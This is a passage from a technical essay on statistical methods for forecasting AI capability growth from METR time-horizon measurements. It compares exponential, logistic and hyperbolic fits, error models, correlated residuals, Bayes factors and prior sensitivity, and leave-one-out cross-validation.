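The paper gives no figure for the sigmoid's ceiling, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates from that summer as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (released in April), 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 (July) and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (August). These suggest about 1 hour 45 minutes at the inflection in early June, and therefore a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

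Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling when the preprint appeared on 9 February 2026. METR's estimate of its horizon, published on 19 December 2025, was 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). On its own, this did not refute the sigmoid, because the estimate is only 1.4 times the ceiling, which is within the usual error for one model.

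Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart eleven days after the preprint, was harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. Its horizon was about 12 hours after METR corrected its code in March. That estimate came from METR's newer task set, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so for a fair comparison the sigmoid's ceiling should be raised to a little over five hours. Only the very bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, was compatible with that ceiling. By November, when Faisal reported horizons of about a working week, the newest models were at more than seven times the adjusted ceiling. The tasks had changed again, but even if the new figures were inflated by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, the corrected horizons would still be about three times the ceiling.

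The two-part model has had a shorter test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about seven hours by July. At the June inflection, reasoning ability has covered half its range and base ability more than half, so the horizon can then grow by less than a factor of four, to a ceiling below about 30 hours. A horizon of 40 hours is above that ceiling, but the change of tasks could explain a gap that small. Steady 3.6-month doublings are also evidence against a plateau, though a fit that includes models from before June would be slow to show one.

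### Replies to the plateau forecast

METR says on its website, without mentioning the paper, that the logistic is a poor fit because the growth of horizons has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data give "wildly different asymptotes". The first reason is too strong, since a logistic with a high enough ceiling fits as well as any exponential. The second is right, and the published fits illustrate it. The logistic on the blog *AGI Progress Journal* levels off at 17 days. That is about 40 times the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues if a day means eight working hours, and about 120 times if it means 24 hours.

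An Astral Codex Ten article more bluntly ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of repeated official forecasts that the growth of solar power would level off and repeated UN projections that falling birth rates would stabilise. These examples were chosen to illustrate one kind of mistake, so they do not show how often plateau forecasts fail.

The article also suggests Lindy's law as a default for people who don't understand what drives a trend. Under this law, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting at least s more. If the AI trend began in 2019, it has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. Lindy's law is in effect a prior on the date of the next change, which a forecaster needs because the data provide so little information about that date. But the result depends on when the trend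 began. If a new trend started with the faster growth of 2024, the chance of a change within two years is 50%.

Growth can also slow without approaching a plateau. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in horizons comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 285. Growth would then still be exponential, but a logistic curve fitted soon after the slowdown could wrongly indicate an approaching ceiling.

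## Measurement scale, error size and correlated residuals

Ge, Bastani and Bastani's sigmoid had a smaller squared error than METR's exponential partly because the two fits used different error scales. A growth curve gives only a central value for each date. To calculate how probable the data are, the analyst must add an error model, which specifies the typical size of the errors, the scale they are measured on, and whether one error makes another more likely. Analysts who fit the same curves to the same data can reach opposite conclusions if their error models differ.

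### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Let f be the curve's value at the date of a measurement y. On the raw scale, y equals f plus a normal error with standard deviation s, in the same units as y. The log-likelihood of n measurements is then

−n ln(s√2π) − Σ(y − f)² / 2s².

On the log scale, log2 y equals log2 f plus a normal error of σ doublings, and the log-likelihood is

−n ln(σ√2π) − Σ(log2 y − log2 f)² / 2σ² − Σ ln(y ln 2).

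The last sum is the change-of-variables term. Without it, the formula gives a probability density per doubling, while the raw-scale formula gives one per minute. The term is the same for every curve, so it cancels when all the curves have log-scale errors, but it has to stay when one model has raw-scale errors and another has log-scale errors.

For the five invented measurements used earlier to introduce Bayesian terms (17, 28, 79, 119 and 239 minutes), the best-fitting exponential has a log-likelihood of −16.9 with raw errors and −17.3 with log errors, so the data only slightly favour raw errors. If the analyst forgets the last term, the log-error version scores +1.7 and seems 120 million times better. Converting the data to hours would then make the raw-error version seem six times better.

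The scale also determines how much each point affects the fit. On the log scale every point has the same weight, but on the raw scale the penalty for missing by a given percentage rises with the square of y. METR's original series runs from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, so a 40% miss on o3 adds about 11 million times as much to the raw-scale penalty as a 40% miss on GPT-2. If a quantity doubles between measurements, the last point has three quarters of the total weight on the raw scale and the last three have 98%.

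Errors in time horizons are roughly proportional to the horizon, which favours the log scale. Equal weights are not quite right even on that scale, because the newest horizons are the least certain. The interval that Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 is 3.6 doublings wide, while the usual interval, a factor of two in each direction, is two doublings wide. If those widths reflect independent errors, Opus 4.6 should have about 30% of the weight of a typical earlier model. The newest point also strongly influences the estimated curvature, so an analyst who weights all points equally may put too much trust in an apparent bend in the curve.

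The newest horizons are also the most sensitive to how METR analyses the results. METR found that correcting the mistaken penalty term in its code lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings, with a smaller effect on earlier models. In the earlier example of twelve points with a hidden bend, the true curve stayed within 0.34 doublings of the straight line at every measured date. A small coding mistake can therefore move the end of a series about as much as a real acceleration would.

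Even on the log scale, errors may not be normal. A measurement five standard deviations from the curve lowers a normal log-likelihood by 12.5, so a single outlying AI model can decide the comparison. Under a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the penalty is only about 5. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, found heavy tails in METR's timings of human experts, where a Student-t distribution predicted held-out timings much better than a log-normal one (log scores of −1,097.5 and −1,164.9; higher is better). Errors in the human timings affect horizons only indirectly, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that they hardly change the doubling time.

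### A hyperbola and an exponential fitted on different scales

In August 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, a forecaster published a comparison that seemed to show hyperbolic growth in METR's time horizons. The forecaster took the idea from condensed-matter physics, where some quantities follow a power law that becomes infinite at a critical point, and fitted the hyperbola y = A/(T − t)^k for several values of k. With k = 1, its mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. The error kept falling until k reached 40, but the forecaster set aside values above 3, partly because exponents in physical systems are usually close to one. The curves for k = 1, 2 and 3 became infinite in November 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, but all three dates have passed and horizons are still finite.

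A second forecaster read the code and found that the program fitted the two curves differently. It chose the hyperbola that minimised squared errors in the raw horizons, but the exponential that minimised squared errors in their logarithms. It then scored both on the raw scale, which gave the hyperbola an advantage.

When the second forecaster fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential fit better, with a total squared error of 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbola with k = 2. A later run gave 0.209 for the hyperbola. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, with an error of 1.29 against about 6.9. The first forecaster agreed that the comparison was invalid and corrected the post.

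A hyperbola approaches an exponential as k increases and T moves further away, because (1 − rt/k)^(−k) approaches e^(rt). In the original results, the error kept falling until k = 40, which already suggested that the best curve was close to exponential.

The exponential fitted to raw horizons doubles every four and a half months, while METR's log-scale fit doubles about every seven. The raw fit mostly reflects the latest models. Extended back to February 2019, it puts GPT-2's horizon at 0.05 seconds, while METR estimated 2 seconds. This error is more than five doublings, but it would add only about three millionths to the total squared error.

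The correction removed the evidence for a hyperbola but did not show that growth was exponential. The second forecaster also tried a double exponential, which accelerates, and a sigmoid, which levels off, and both fitted about as well as the exponential.

### How the unit changes the shape

Suppose a model's underlying ability θ rises steadily, by v units a year, and the horizon h depends on it through log2 h = u(θ). The horizon then grows at v × u′(θ) doublings a year, and its curvature is

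c = ½v²u″(θ).

This is zero only where u is a straight line. Anywhere else, steady progress in ability produces a bend in the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian, for example, found that tasks hardly become harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. They fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the models, relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming a straight line. The curve was close to straight outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

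Suppose difficulty rises a fifth as fast in the flat stretch as elsewhere. A series of models that normally gains two doublings a year would then cross from 2 to 30 minutes in under five months, instead of nearly two years. A parabola fitted to data that end during this jump would bend upward, and one fitted to data that start during it would bend downward, even if ability rose steadily throughout.

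The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's scores, but it explains less of the speed-up in METR's published chart than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted rescaled ability estimates instead of horizons, the estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). They think this is because METR's method estimates each model's horizon from tasks of every length, so a local flat stretch in the curve has little influence. The jump appears mainly in the corrected horizons.

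Another definition of the horizon changes the trend much more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the task length at which a model's success curve crosses that of METR's human testers. This crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. METR's formula shows how that can happen. If β is the slope of the model's success curve, and h′ and β′ are the humans' horizon and slope, the curves cross at

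log t = (β log h − β′ log h′) / (β − β′).

If the slopes stay fixed, each doubling of h moves the crossing point by β/(β − β′) doublings. If the human slope is 72% of the model's, the crossing point's growth rate is therefore 3.6 times that of h. If the model's slope instead drifts towards the human one, the same test runs can show the crossing point growing hyperbolically, reaching infinity at a finite date, while the 50% horizon keeps growing exponentially.

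General capability has no natural unit, so rankings of models cannot show which growth curve is correct. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours of human working time to twelve, was larger than all previous progress when measured in hours, but it was only 1.3 of the roughly 14 doublings since GPT-2. Neither scale is a better measure of capability itself. This is a good reason to distrust statements that "AI capability" is growing exponentially, but forecasters can still compare curves for definite quantities such as human working time, dollars and arithmetic operations.

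### Errors that are not independent

The likelihoods above assume that each measurement's error is independent of the others, but in AI data this is often false. Successive models from one developer may share a base model or training data, so if one is above the trend, the next probably will be too. A chip shortage or a new training method can push many developers' models off the trend for months.

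A single model's results are also correlated with each other. If a model's repeated runs on a task were independent, Nguyen and Fithian would have expected all of them to agree in about 60% of cases, but they agreed in 83%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, for example, eight runs contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

For a time series, suppose neighbouring errors have correlation ρ, errors two steps apart have correlation ρ², and so on. In a long series, this multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …, which equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The effective sample size is therefore

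n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

If successive residuals have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, 20 data points carry about as much information as 20 × 0.4/1.6 = 5 independent ones. An analyst who ignores the correlation therefore overstates the log likelihood ratio roughly fourfold, and a likelihood ratio of 400 to 1 should be only about 400^(1/4), or 4.5 to 1.

Series that contain only record-setting models, such as METR's, are also biased upward, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measurement error happens to be positive. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR mainly adds models it expects to push the frontier. If several equally good models compete and each has an error of half a doubling, the highest-scoring of two will be 0.28 doublings too high on average, and the highest-scoring of ten 0.77. An increase from two competitors to ten would therefore add about half a doubling to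 the trend. If most of the new competitors arrived late in the series, the record would bend upward even if the underlying growth were exponential.

A lucky record also excludes later models until one of them beats it, so the errors in the series depend on one another. Thirty-six monthly values of the current record still contain only ten measurements if they are based on ten models. Fitting all the tested models, including those that set no record, reduces the bias. Repeating the comparison on differently prepared data, as Epoch AI did with four versions, shows how much the result depends on the preparation.

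### Trend lines and random walks

Correlation matters most when shocks never fade. A straight trend with independent errors is

log2 y_t = a + bt + e_t,

while a random walk with drift is

log2 y_t = log2 y_(t−1) + b + e_t.

The trend model and the random walk both grow exponentially on average, but their forecasts differ after an unexpected result. Suppose a new training method lifts one quarter's result half a doubling above expectations. The trend model predicts that the next result will be back on the old line. In the random walk, the gain is permanent and growth continues from the new level.

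To forecast τ steps ahead with a random walk, the analyst starts from the latest value and adds τ times the average of the last m changes. If each shock has standard deviation K, the forecast error has variance

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first part comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the average growth rate. That average depends only on the first and last values, because the values between them cancel.

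With twelve quarterly measurements, m is 11. If K is half a doubling, the random walk's forecast five years (20 quarters) ahead has a standard deviation of 3.8 doublings, compared with 1.2 for the straight trend in the earlier twelve-point example. The curve is exponential in both cases, but the 95% interval extends a factor of about 160 in each direction for the random walk and a factor of 5 for the trend.

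Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. At each possible date, they estimated the average rate of change from six years of data and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total. On average, the random walk was more accurate than a regression on time, especially for short forecasts.

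The errors grew with forecast length much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Correlated shocks explained the difference. Farmer and Lafond let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors. With that value, the variance that builds up over a long period is (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) = 1.9 times as large as with independent shocks of the same size. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave a θ of only 0.25, but most of the series had only 15 or 20 points, too few to estimate the correlation well. Heavy-tailed shocks did not explain the larger errors, because in simulations they mostly affected short forecasts.

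Shared shocks also make it harder to tell which forecasting rule is better. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall as cumulative production rises. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and when one rule's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction. Thousands of forecasts can therefore provide far fewer independent tests of one rule against another.

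### Bends produced by correlated errors

Correlated errors can also make exponential growth look superexponential. Suppose an analyst takes twelve quarterly measurements of a quantity whose underlying growth rate never changes, fits a parabola on the log scale, and tests the curvature c at the usual 5% level. The test assumes independent errors and estimates their size from the scatter around the parabola. The percentages in the last two rows are approximate:

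| Actual errors | True variance of c, relative to the reported variance | How often the test finds a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 5% |
| Correlated, ρ = 0.6 | 3.0 | about 24% |
| Random walk | 5.5 | about 37% |

A slow drift away from the line and back looks like a gentle curve, so the parabola fits much of it. The remaining scatter is then too small, which makes the estimate of c look more precise than it is. About half of these spurious curves bend upward, so a random walk would produce an apparently significant acceleration nearly one time in five.

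The remedy is to include the residual correlation ρ in the likelihood, give it a prior, and estimate it together with the curve. This usually weakens the evidence for a bend, because a run of points on one side of the line can now be attributed to correlated residuals as well as to curvature. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series much too short for the standard tests that distinguish a random walk from a trend. Many AI series are as short or shorter, so the forecaster's prior on ρ can affect the estimated curvature almost as much as the measurements do.

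## Bayes factors and their sensitivity to the prior

A forecaster's prior matters even more for choosing between curves than for estimating a curvature. The standard Bayesian comparison scores each curve by its average fit over the prior, so a very wide prior, even one meant to express ignorance, can make weak evidence of acceleration look like strong evidence for a plain exponential.

### The marginal likelihood and the Bayes factor

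For a model M with parameters θ, averaging the probability of the data y over the prior gives the marginal likelihood:

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, and Bayes' rule turns it into odds:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

A forecaster who initially thinks an exponential is twice as probable as a parabola, and then finds a Bayes factor of 3 for the exponential, ends up with odds of 6 to 1 for the exponential, or a probability of 86%.

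Harold Jeffreys developed the Bayes factor method in the 1930s. In *Bayes Factors*, Kass and Raftery (1995) give a rough scale for interpreting the results. They call a factor below 3 "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 positive evidence, 20 to 150 strong, and above 150 very strong.

### Three answers from the same twelve points

The invented series of twelve quarterly measurements had a true curvature of c = 0.3. If the best-fitting parabola has exactly that curvature, with a standard error of s = 0.215, the estimate is z = 1.4 standard errors from zero.

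The exponential model fixes c at zero. The rival model gives c a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ, in doublings per year squared. Both models have the same broad priors on the average level and on the slope in the middle of the window, and these cancel in the ratio. (They would not cancel so neatly if the analyst measured time from, say, 2019, because the slope at that date depends on the curvature.)

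If growth is exponential, the estimate of c comes from a normal distribution with variance s². If c itself varies with variance τ², the estimate has variance s² + τ². The Bayes factor for the exponential is the ratio of these two densities at the observed estimate:

√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²)).

For τ = 3, the square root is 14.0 and the exponential term is 0.38, so their product is 5.3. The table's second column shows the parabola's average likelihood relative to its likelihood at the best-fitting c. The exponential's likelihood is 38% of that best-fit value.

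| Prior scale τ | Parabola's average likelihood, as share of its peak | Bayes factor for the exponential | Probability of the exponential, from even odds | Posterior for c within the parabola model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42% | 0.90 | 47% | 0.198 ± 0.175 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 5.3 | 84% | 0.298 ± 0.214 |
| 30 | 0.72% | 53 | 98% | 0.300 ± 0.215 |

On Kass and Raftery's scale, the same twelve measurements provide almost no evidence, positive evidence for an exponential, or strong evidence for an exponential, depending on the prior.

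The second column shows how averaging penalises a flexible curve. With the best-fitting c, the parabola makes the data 2.6 times as probable as the exponential does. But the prior also covers values of c that fit very badly, and these lower the average. About two thirds of the prior lies within two standard errors of the estimate when τ = 0.3, 11% when τ = 3, and 1% when τ = 30. Some penalty is desirable, because a model that could have fitted almost any result deserves less credit for fitting this one. But the size of the penalty depends on how much prior weight the analyst gave to absurd values of c.

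The last column hardly changes. Widening the prior from 3 to 30 moves the posterior mean of c by 0.0015, less than 1% of its standard deviation, while the Bayes factor grows tenfold. An analyst who only wanted to estimate c could reasonably ignore the prior's width. But the forecast averaged over both models depends strongly on it. Five years after the window, the forecast exceeds the straight line by 4.3 doublings with τ = 0.3, 2.0 with τ = 3 and 0.2 with τ = 30.

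Statisticians call this the Jeffreys-Lindley effect, or paradox. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives the limiting form for a wide prior:

Bayes factor for the simpler model ≈ (τ/s) × exp(−z²/2).

The first factor grows without limit as the prior widens, regardless of the data. With τ = 30, the Bayes factor still favors the exponential by 1.6 to 1 when the estimate is three standard errors from zero, although a significance test would reject the exponential with a p-value of about 0.003.

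Data covering a longer period can produce the same conflict if τ stays fixed. Spreading the twelve points over six years would reduce s to 0.054. An estimate 1.4 standard errors from zero would then give a factor of 21 for the exponential with τ = 3, up from 5.3. The factor rises because the estimated curvature would be only 0.075, while the prior puts most of its probability on much larger values. The arithmetic is correct in every case, but the assumption that curvature is typically around 3 in size needs justification.

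### Ceilings, singularity dates and one-sided bends

Unlike curvature, the ceiling of a logistic curve has no obvious zero point and no natural symmetry around one, because an exponential corresponds to an infinite ceiling.

Suppose a series rules out any logistic ceiling K below four times the latest measurement, but fits every higher ceiling as well as it fits an exponential. A prior that is uniform over log K, from the latest measurement to a thousand times that level, spans about ten doublings, of which the data exclude two. The logistic's average likelihood is therefore 80% of the exponential's, and the Bayes factor for the exponential is 1.25. Extending the range to a million times the latest measurement reduces the factor to about 1.1. Widening this prior moves the factor towards one because the added ceilings all fit well, whereas widening the prior on c adds values that fit badly.

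Another analyst spreads the prior evenly over 1/K instead, because the ceiling K enters the growth equation only in that form. Three quarters of this prior lies on ceilings below four times the latest level, so the Bayes factor is 4. Both priors are flat, but over different quantities, and the data cannot determine which quantity is the right one to use.

The singularity date T of a hyperbola is also sensitive to the prior, and more alarmingly so. If a quantity currently doubles twice a year, T is k/1.39 years away, where k is the hyperbola's exponent. If k can range from 1 to 40, a uniform prior on k puts the median singularity date about 15 years away, while a uniform prior on the growth exponent p = 1 + 1/k, over the same curves, puts it about 17 months away.

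Cousins reviews several attempts to derive a default scale for the prior from the data. One popular choice is the unit-information prior, which carries as much information as a single observation. He doubts that this prior means much when nobody can say what counts as one observation, and he quotes the statisticians Berger and Delampady, who hold that tests of a precise hypothesis have no objective Bayesian analysis. The prior scale for ceilings and singularity dates therefore has to come from outside the series, for instance from theoretical arguments about what drives growth.

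Many forecasters restrict c to non-negative values because they use the logistic model for slowing growth. With a half-normal prior, this restriction divides the Bayes factor by 2 × P(c > 0), where P(c > 0) is the posterior probability that c is positive under the unrestricted prior. The three factors in the table become 0.52, 2.9 and 29. If the estimate had been −0.3 instead, the first factor would have risen from 0.9 to 3.5, so the restriction shifts the Bayes factor toward whichever conclusion the sign of the estimate suggests.

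The restriction also prevents the accelerating model from indicating steady growth. If the estimate of c were zero, the restricted model with τ = 0.3 would still have a posterior mean of 0.14 for c, which adds 5.8 doublings to the five-year forecast. An analyst who uses this prior therefore needs to keep both the exponential and a slowing curve in the comparison.

### Computing the factor

When one model is a special case of the other, the Savage-Dickey ratio gives the Bayes factor without the integral. The ratio is the larger model's posterior density at the special value divided by its prior density there. For τ = 3, the posterior density at c = 0 is 0.706 and the prior density is 0.133, which gives 5.3 again. The analyst needs only a simulated posterior for c and a good estimate of its density at zero. The method requires matching priors on the shared parameters, and the density estimate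 becomes unreliable when zero is far in the tail of the posterior or at the edge of a one-sided prior.

A logistic and a hyperbola are not special cases of each other, so the analyst has to compute both marginal likelihoods. Averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior is simple but wasteful: with τ = 30, about 99 draws in 100 would land on curvatures that the data rule out. Bridge sampling, which grew out of a method by Meng and Wong that Kass and Raftery describe as promising, uses two sets of draws. One comes from the posterior and the other from a convenient distribution g, often a normal fitted to the posterior. For a suitable weighting function h,

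p(y | M) = average over g of [h(θ) p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M)] / average over the posterior of [h(θ) g(θ)].

A good h gives most weight to the region where the two distributions overlap, which keeps a few extreme draws from dominating either average. Bridge sampling can be very accurate, but it doesn't make the prior more sensible.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) seems to avoid the prior altogether. For a model with d fitted parameters and n observations,

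BIC = −2 ln(maximum likelihood) + d ln n,

and half the difference between two models' BICs approximates the log of their Bayes factor. For the twelve points this gives √12 × exp(−z²/2) = 1.3 in favour of the exponential. The prior has not gone away, though. Kass and Raftery explain that BIC works best as an approximation for a unit-information prior, which here means τ = 0.74. The exact factor for that prior is 1.5. For other priors the error does not vanish even in very large samples.

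BIC has further problems with only a dozen points. It derives from Laplace's method, which treats the posterior as roughly normal, and Kass and Raftery find samples smaller than five times the number of parameters "worrisome". A parabola with an unknown error size has four parameters, so it would need at least 20 points. When the data cannot locate the logistic's ceiling, K, the posterior for K is far from normal. BIC still penalizes the logistic by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, for including K, whereas the exact penalty under the even prior on log K was 1.25 or less.

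The value of n is also debatable. METR's 2025 results cover twelve models but about 16,000 runs. Counting runs as observations, with everything else unchanged, would raise the factor from 1.3 to 48. Kass and Raftery's rule is that n should grow at the same rate as the information about the parameters. For curvature over time, this suggests using the number of models.

### Setting and checking the prior

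*Marginal liklihood and the Lindley paradox* (Yao, 2021) gives two ways to avoid the paradox, both taken from a history by Wagenmakers and Ly. A forecaster can avoid using a vague prior or avoid testing an exact value. Avoiding a vague prior is easier if the forecaster thinks about doubling times, since few people have intuitions about doublings per year squared.

Over the three-year window, the growth rate goes from 2 − 3c to 2 + 3c doublings a year, so a curvature of c = 0.22 doubles the rate and c = 0.4 quadruples it. A forecaster who is 95% sure that the doubling time changed by no more than a factor of four in either direction would therefore set τ to about 0.2, which gives a Bayes factor of 0.87.

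An analyst can quickly spot a bad prior by drawing curves from it, before using any data, and checking whether they are believable. With τ = 3, capability shrinks at one end of the window in 82% of the simulated curves. The share is 98% with τ = 30 and 3% with τ = 0.3. Nobody who studies AI progress expects models to have been getting worse for part of the last three years, so the wider priors express a confident belief in wild swings rather than ignorance.

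Since no value of τ is uniquely right, an analyst should report the factor over a range. Kass and Raftery suggest halving and doubling the prior's standard deviation. For τ of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6, the factors are 0.89, 0.90 and 1.25, all too close to one to matter. In their example, an experiment on people's errors in database queries, the researchers tried about ten million combinations of 15 prior settings. The factor fell from 8 under the original prior to 3 under the least favourable prior they considered reasonable, and they concluded that there was some but not strong evidence.

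With these data, no normal prior centred on zero, whatever its width, can give a Bayes factor above 1.15 to 1 in favour of a bend. Someone who reports much stronger support for acceleration from a similar series must have used a prior centred on acceleration or made different assumptions about the errors.

A further simulation shows how often, and how strongly, the Bayes factor would favour each curve. If the true curvature is 0.3 and the analyst uses τ = 0.3, the factor favours the bent curve in 55% of repetitions, reaching at least 3 in 20% and at least 20 in 3%. If growth is truly exponential, the factor still favours the bent curve in 20% of repetitions, and it can never exceed 1.7 in favour of the exponential, because many gently bent curves would also produce an estimated curvature of exactly zero. With τ = 3, the factor would favour the exponential in 82% of repetitions in which growth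 was accelerating. An analyst who ran this simulation before seeing the measurements would know that twelve points were unlikely to give a decisive result.

### The dispute over Bayes factors

Defenders and critics of the method accept this arithmetic but disagree about whether a quantity this sensitive to the prior is a good basis for comparing models.

Kass and Raftery defend the Bayes factor partly as a measure of prediction. The log of a model's marginal likelihood equals the sum of its log scores for predicting each observation from the ones before it, so a Bayes factor compares how well two models predicted the data and does not require either to be true. They also value it because it can support the simpler model, whereas a significance test can only fail to reject that model, and because it can easily compare curves that are not special cases of one another.

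Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, extend the predictive reading in a way that helps both sides. Suppose an analyst holds out p of the n observations, predicts each of them from the remaining n − p, and averages the log scores over every possible choice of held-out points. Call the result S(p). Fong and Holmes prove that

ln p(y | M) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n).

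The marginal likelihood is thus a form of cross-validation that covers every size of held-out set. The last term, S(n), scores predictions made from the prior alone, without any data. Determining a parabola takes at least three points, so with twelve measurements, three of the twelve terms score predictions that the parabola model makes from fewer than three points.

Fong and Holmes simulate 100 points along a sloping straight line. With a prior standard deviation of 1 on the slope, the marginal likelihood correctly favors the line over a constant by about 13 to 1. With a standard deviation of 100, it favors the constant by about 7 to 1. They propose dropping the terms with the least training data, and once they require 10% of the points for training, the line is favored under every prior they tried. Kass and Raftery list similar earlier methods, such as partial and intrinsic Bayes factors.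 This remedy is hard to apply to a short series. Ten percent of twelve points is about one point, too few to fit a parabola, and reserving half leaves only six to distinguish the curves.

Researchers also disagree about what a model's probability means if every model is wrong. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, object that as data accumulate, Bayesian model probabilities settle on a single model even when none is correct. They also reject looking for a single number to decide between models. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, answer that the probabilities express only relative plausibility within a chosen set, and that the same objection would apply to the probabilities of parameter values, which the critics use freely. To illustrate, they split the possible values of an unknown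 success rate into three intervals and treat each as a model. Averaging the three models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives exactly the same answer as estimating the rate in the ordinary way.

The example does show that Bayes' rule applies in the same way to models and parameters. But its three intervals share one continuous prior, whereas a forecaster comparing an exponential with a parabola places a lump of probability on c = 0. Because of that lump, the width of the prior on the other values of c has a large influence on the comparison.

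Choosing a single model matters more when another sample of data could favour a different one. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, reanalysed a well-known comparison of nine variants of a macroeconomic model, in which one variant had a posterior probability of 99%. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resamples, one variant had a posterior probability above 99%, but the variant differed between resamples, and five variants exceeded 99% at least once.

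Oelrich and colleagues also derived how much a log Bayes factor varies between samples in linear regression. It varies more when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they have a lot of unshared flexibility, and when they understate the noise. For the twelve points with τ = 3, their result gives a standard deviation of 1.6 for the log factor, or a factor of about 5 in either direction. If the true measurement errors were twice as large as assumed, the typical swing would be a factor of about 50. The exponential, plateau and singularity that a forecaster compares are widely separated curves, and there is good reason to suspect that the errors in AI series are larger than they look.

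The most important disagreement for growth curves is over whether to put a lump of prior probability on a single parameter value. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (Gelman and Yao, 2020) accepts Bayes factors for truly discrete questions, such as whether someone was at the scene of a crime, but objects to using them to decide whether a continuous coefficient belongs in a model. In its example, widening the prior on a slope from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the Bayes factor by about 100 and leaves the estimated slope essentially unchanged. Vehtari and colleagues would usually keep the larger model, with a carefully chosen prior, and let the coefficient be small if the data support that.

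Kass and Raftery reply that scientists routinely act as if simple laws were exact, and that an exact value approximates a narrow range around it well, as long as the range is less than about half a standard error wide. For the twelve points, that means curvatures within about 0.05 of zero. The approximation works for fitting the data, but a curvature of 0.05 changes the five-year forecast by two doublings. The case for a lump of prior probability at zero is also weaker here than in Cousins's field, where physicists have strong reasons to believe that some quantities are exactly zero. No comparable law requires AI capabilities to grow at a constant rate.

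Wide priors still produce overconfident odds even without the lump. With τ of 3 or 30, the posterior odds that the curve bends upward rather than downward are about 11 to 1, which is far too high for an estimate 1.4 standard errors from zero. Gelman and Yao warn similarly about an estimate one standard error from zero, for which a flat prior implies odds of 5 to 1 that they would not want to bet on. A forecaster with τ = 30 can therefore use the same twelve points to report odds of 53 to 1 for an exponential over a parabola and 11 to 1 for acceleration over deceleration.

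With τ = 0.3, the odds of an upward bend fall to 7 to 1, and the forecast then depends heavily on whether the prior places a lump of probability on an exact exponential. Without the lump, the central forecast five years out is 8.2 doublings above the straight line. With half the prior probability in the lump, it is 4.3 doublings above the line, which lowers the forecast capability by a factor of about 15.

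## Leave-one-out cross-validation

Cross-validation fits each curve to part of the data and scores its predictions of the rest. Because each curve is fitted to some data before it is scored, the score depends much less on the width of the prior than the Bayes factor does. Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) predicts each observation from all the others.

### Scoring held-out measurements

LOO estimates the expected log predictive density (ELPD). Suppose someone repeated a study and obtained n new values ỹ at the same dates. The ELPD is the log of the probability density that the fitted model gives to each new value, averaged over the values that could occur and summed over the dates:

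ELPD = Σ ∫ p_true(ỹᵢ) ln p(ỹᵢ | y) dỹᵢ.

Nobody knows the true distribution, so LOO uses the actual measurements as stand-ins for new ones:

ELPD_LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ),

where y₋ᵢ means all the data except observation i. Higher scores are better. Scoring a model on the same data that it was fitted to would overstate its accuracy, especially for a flexible curve.

For a line or parabola with flat priors and a known error size σ, each term has a simple form:

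−½ ln(2πσ²/(1 − hᵢ)) − eᵢ²/(2σ²(1 − hᵢ)).

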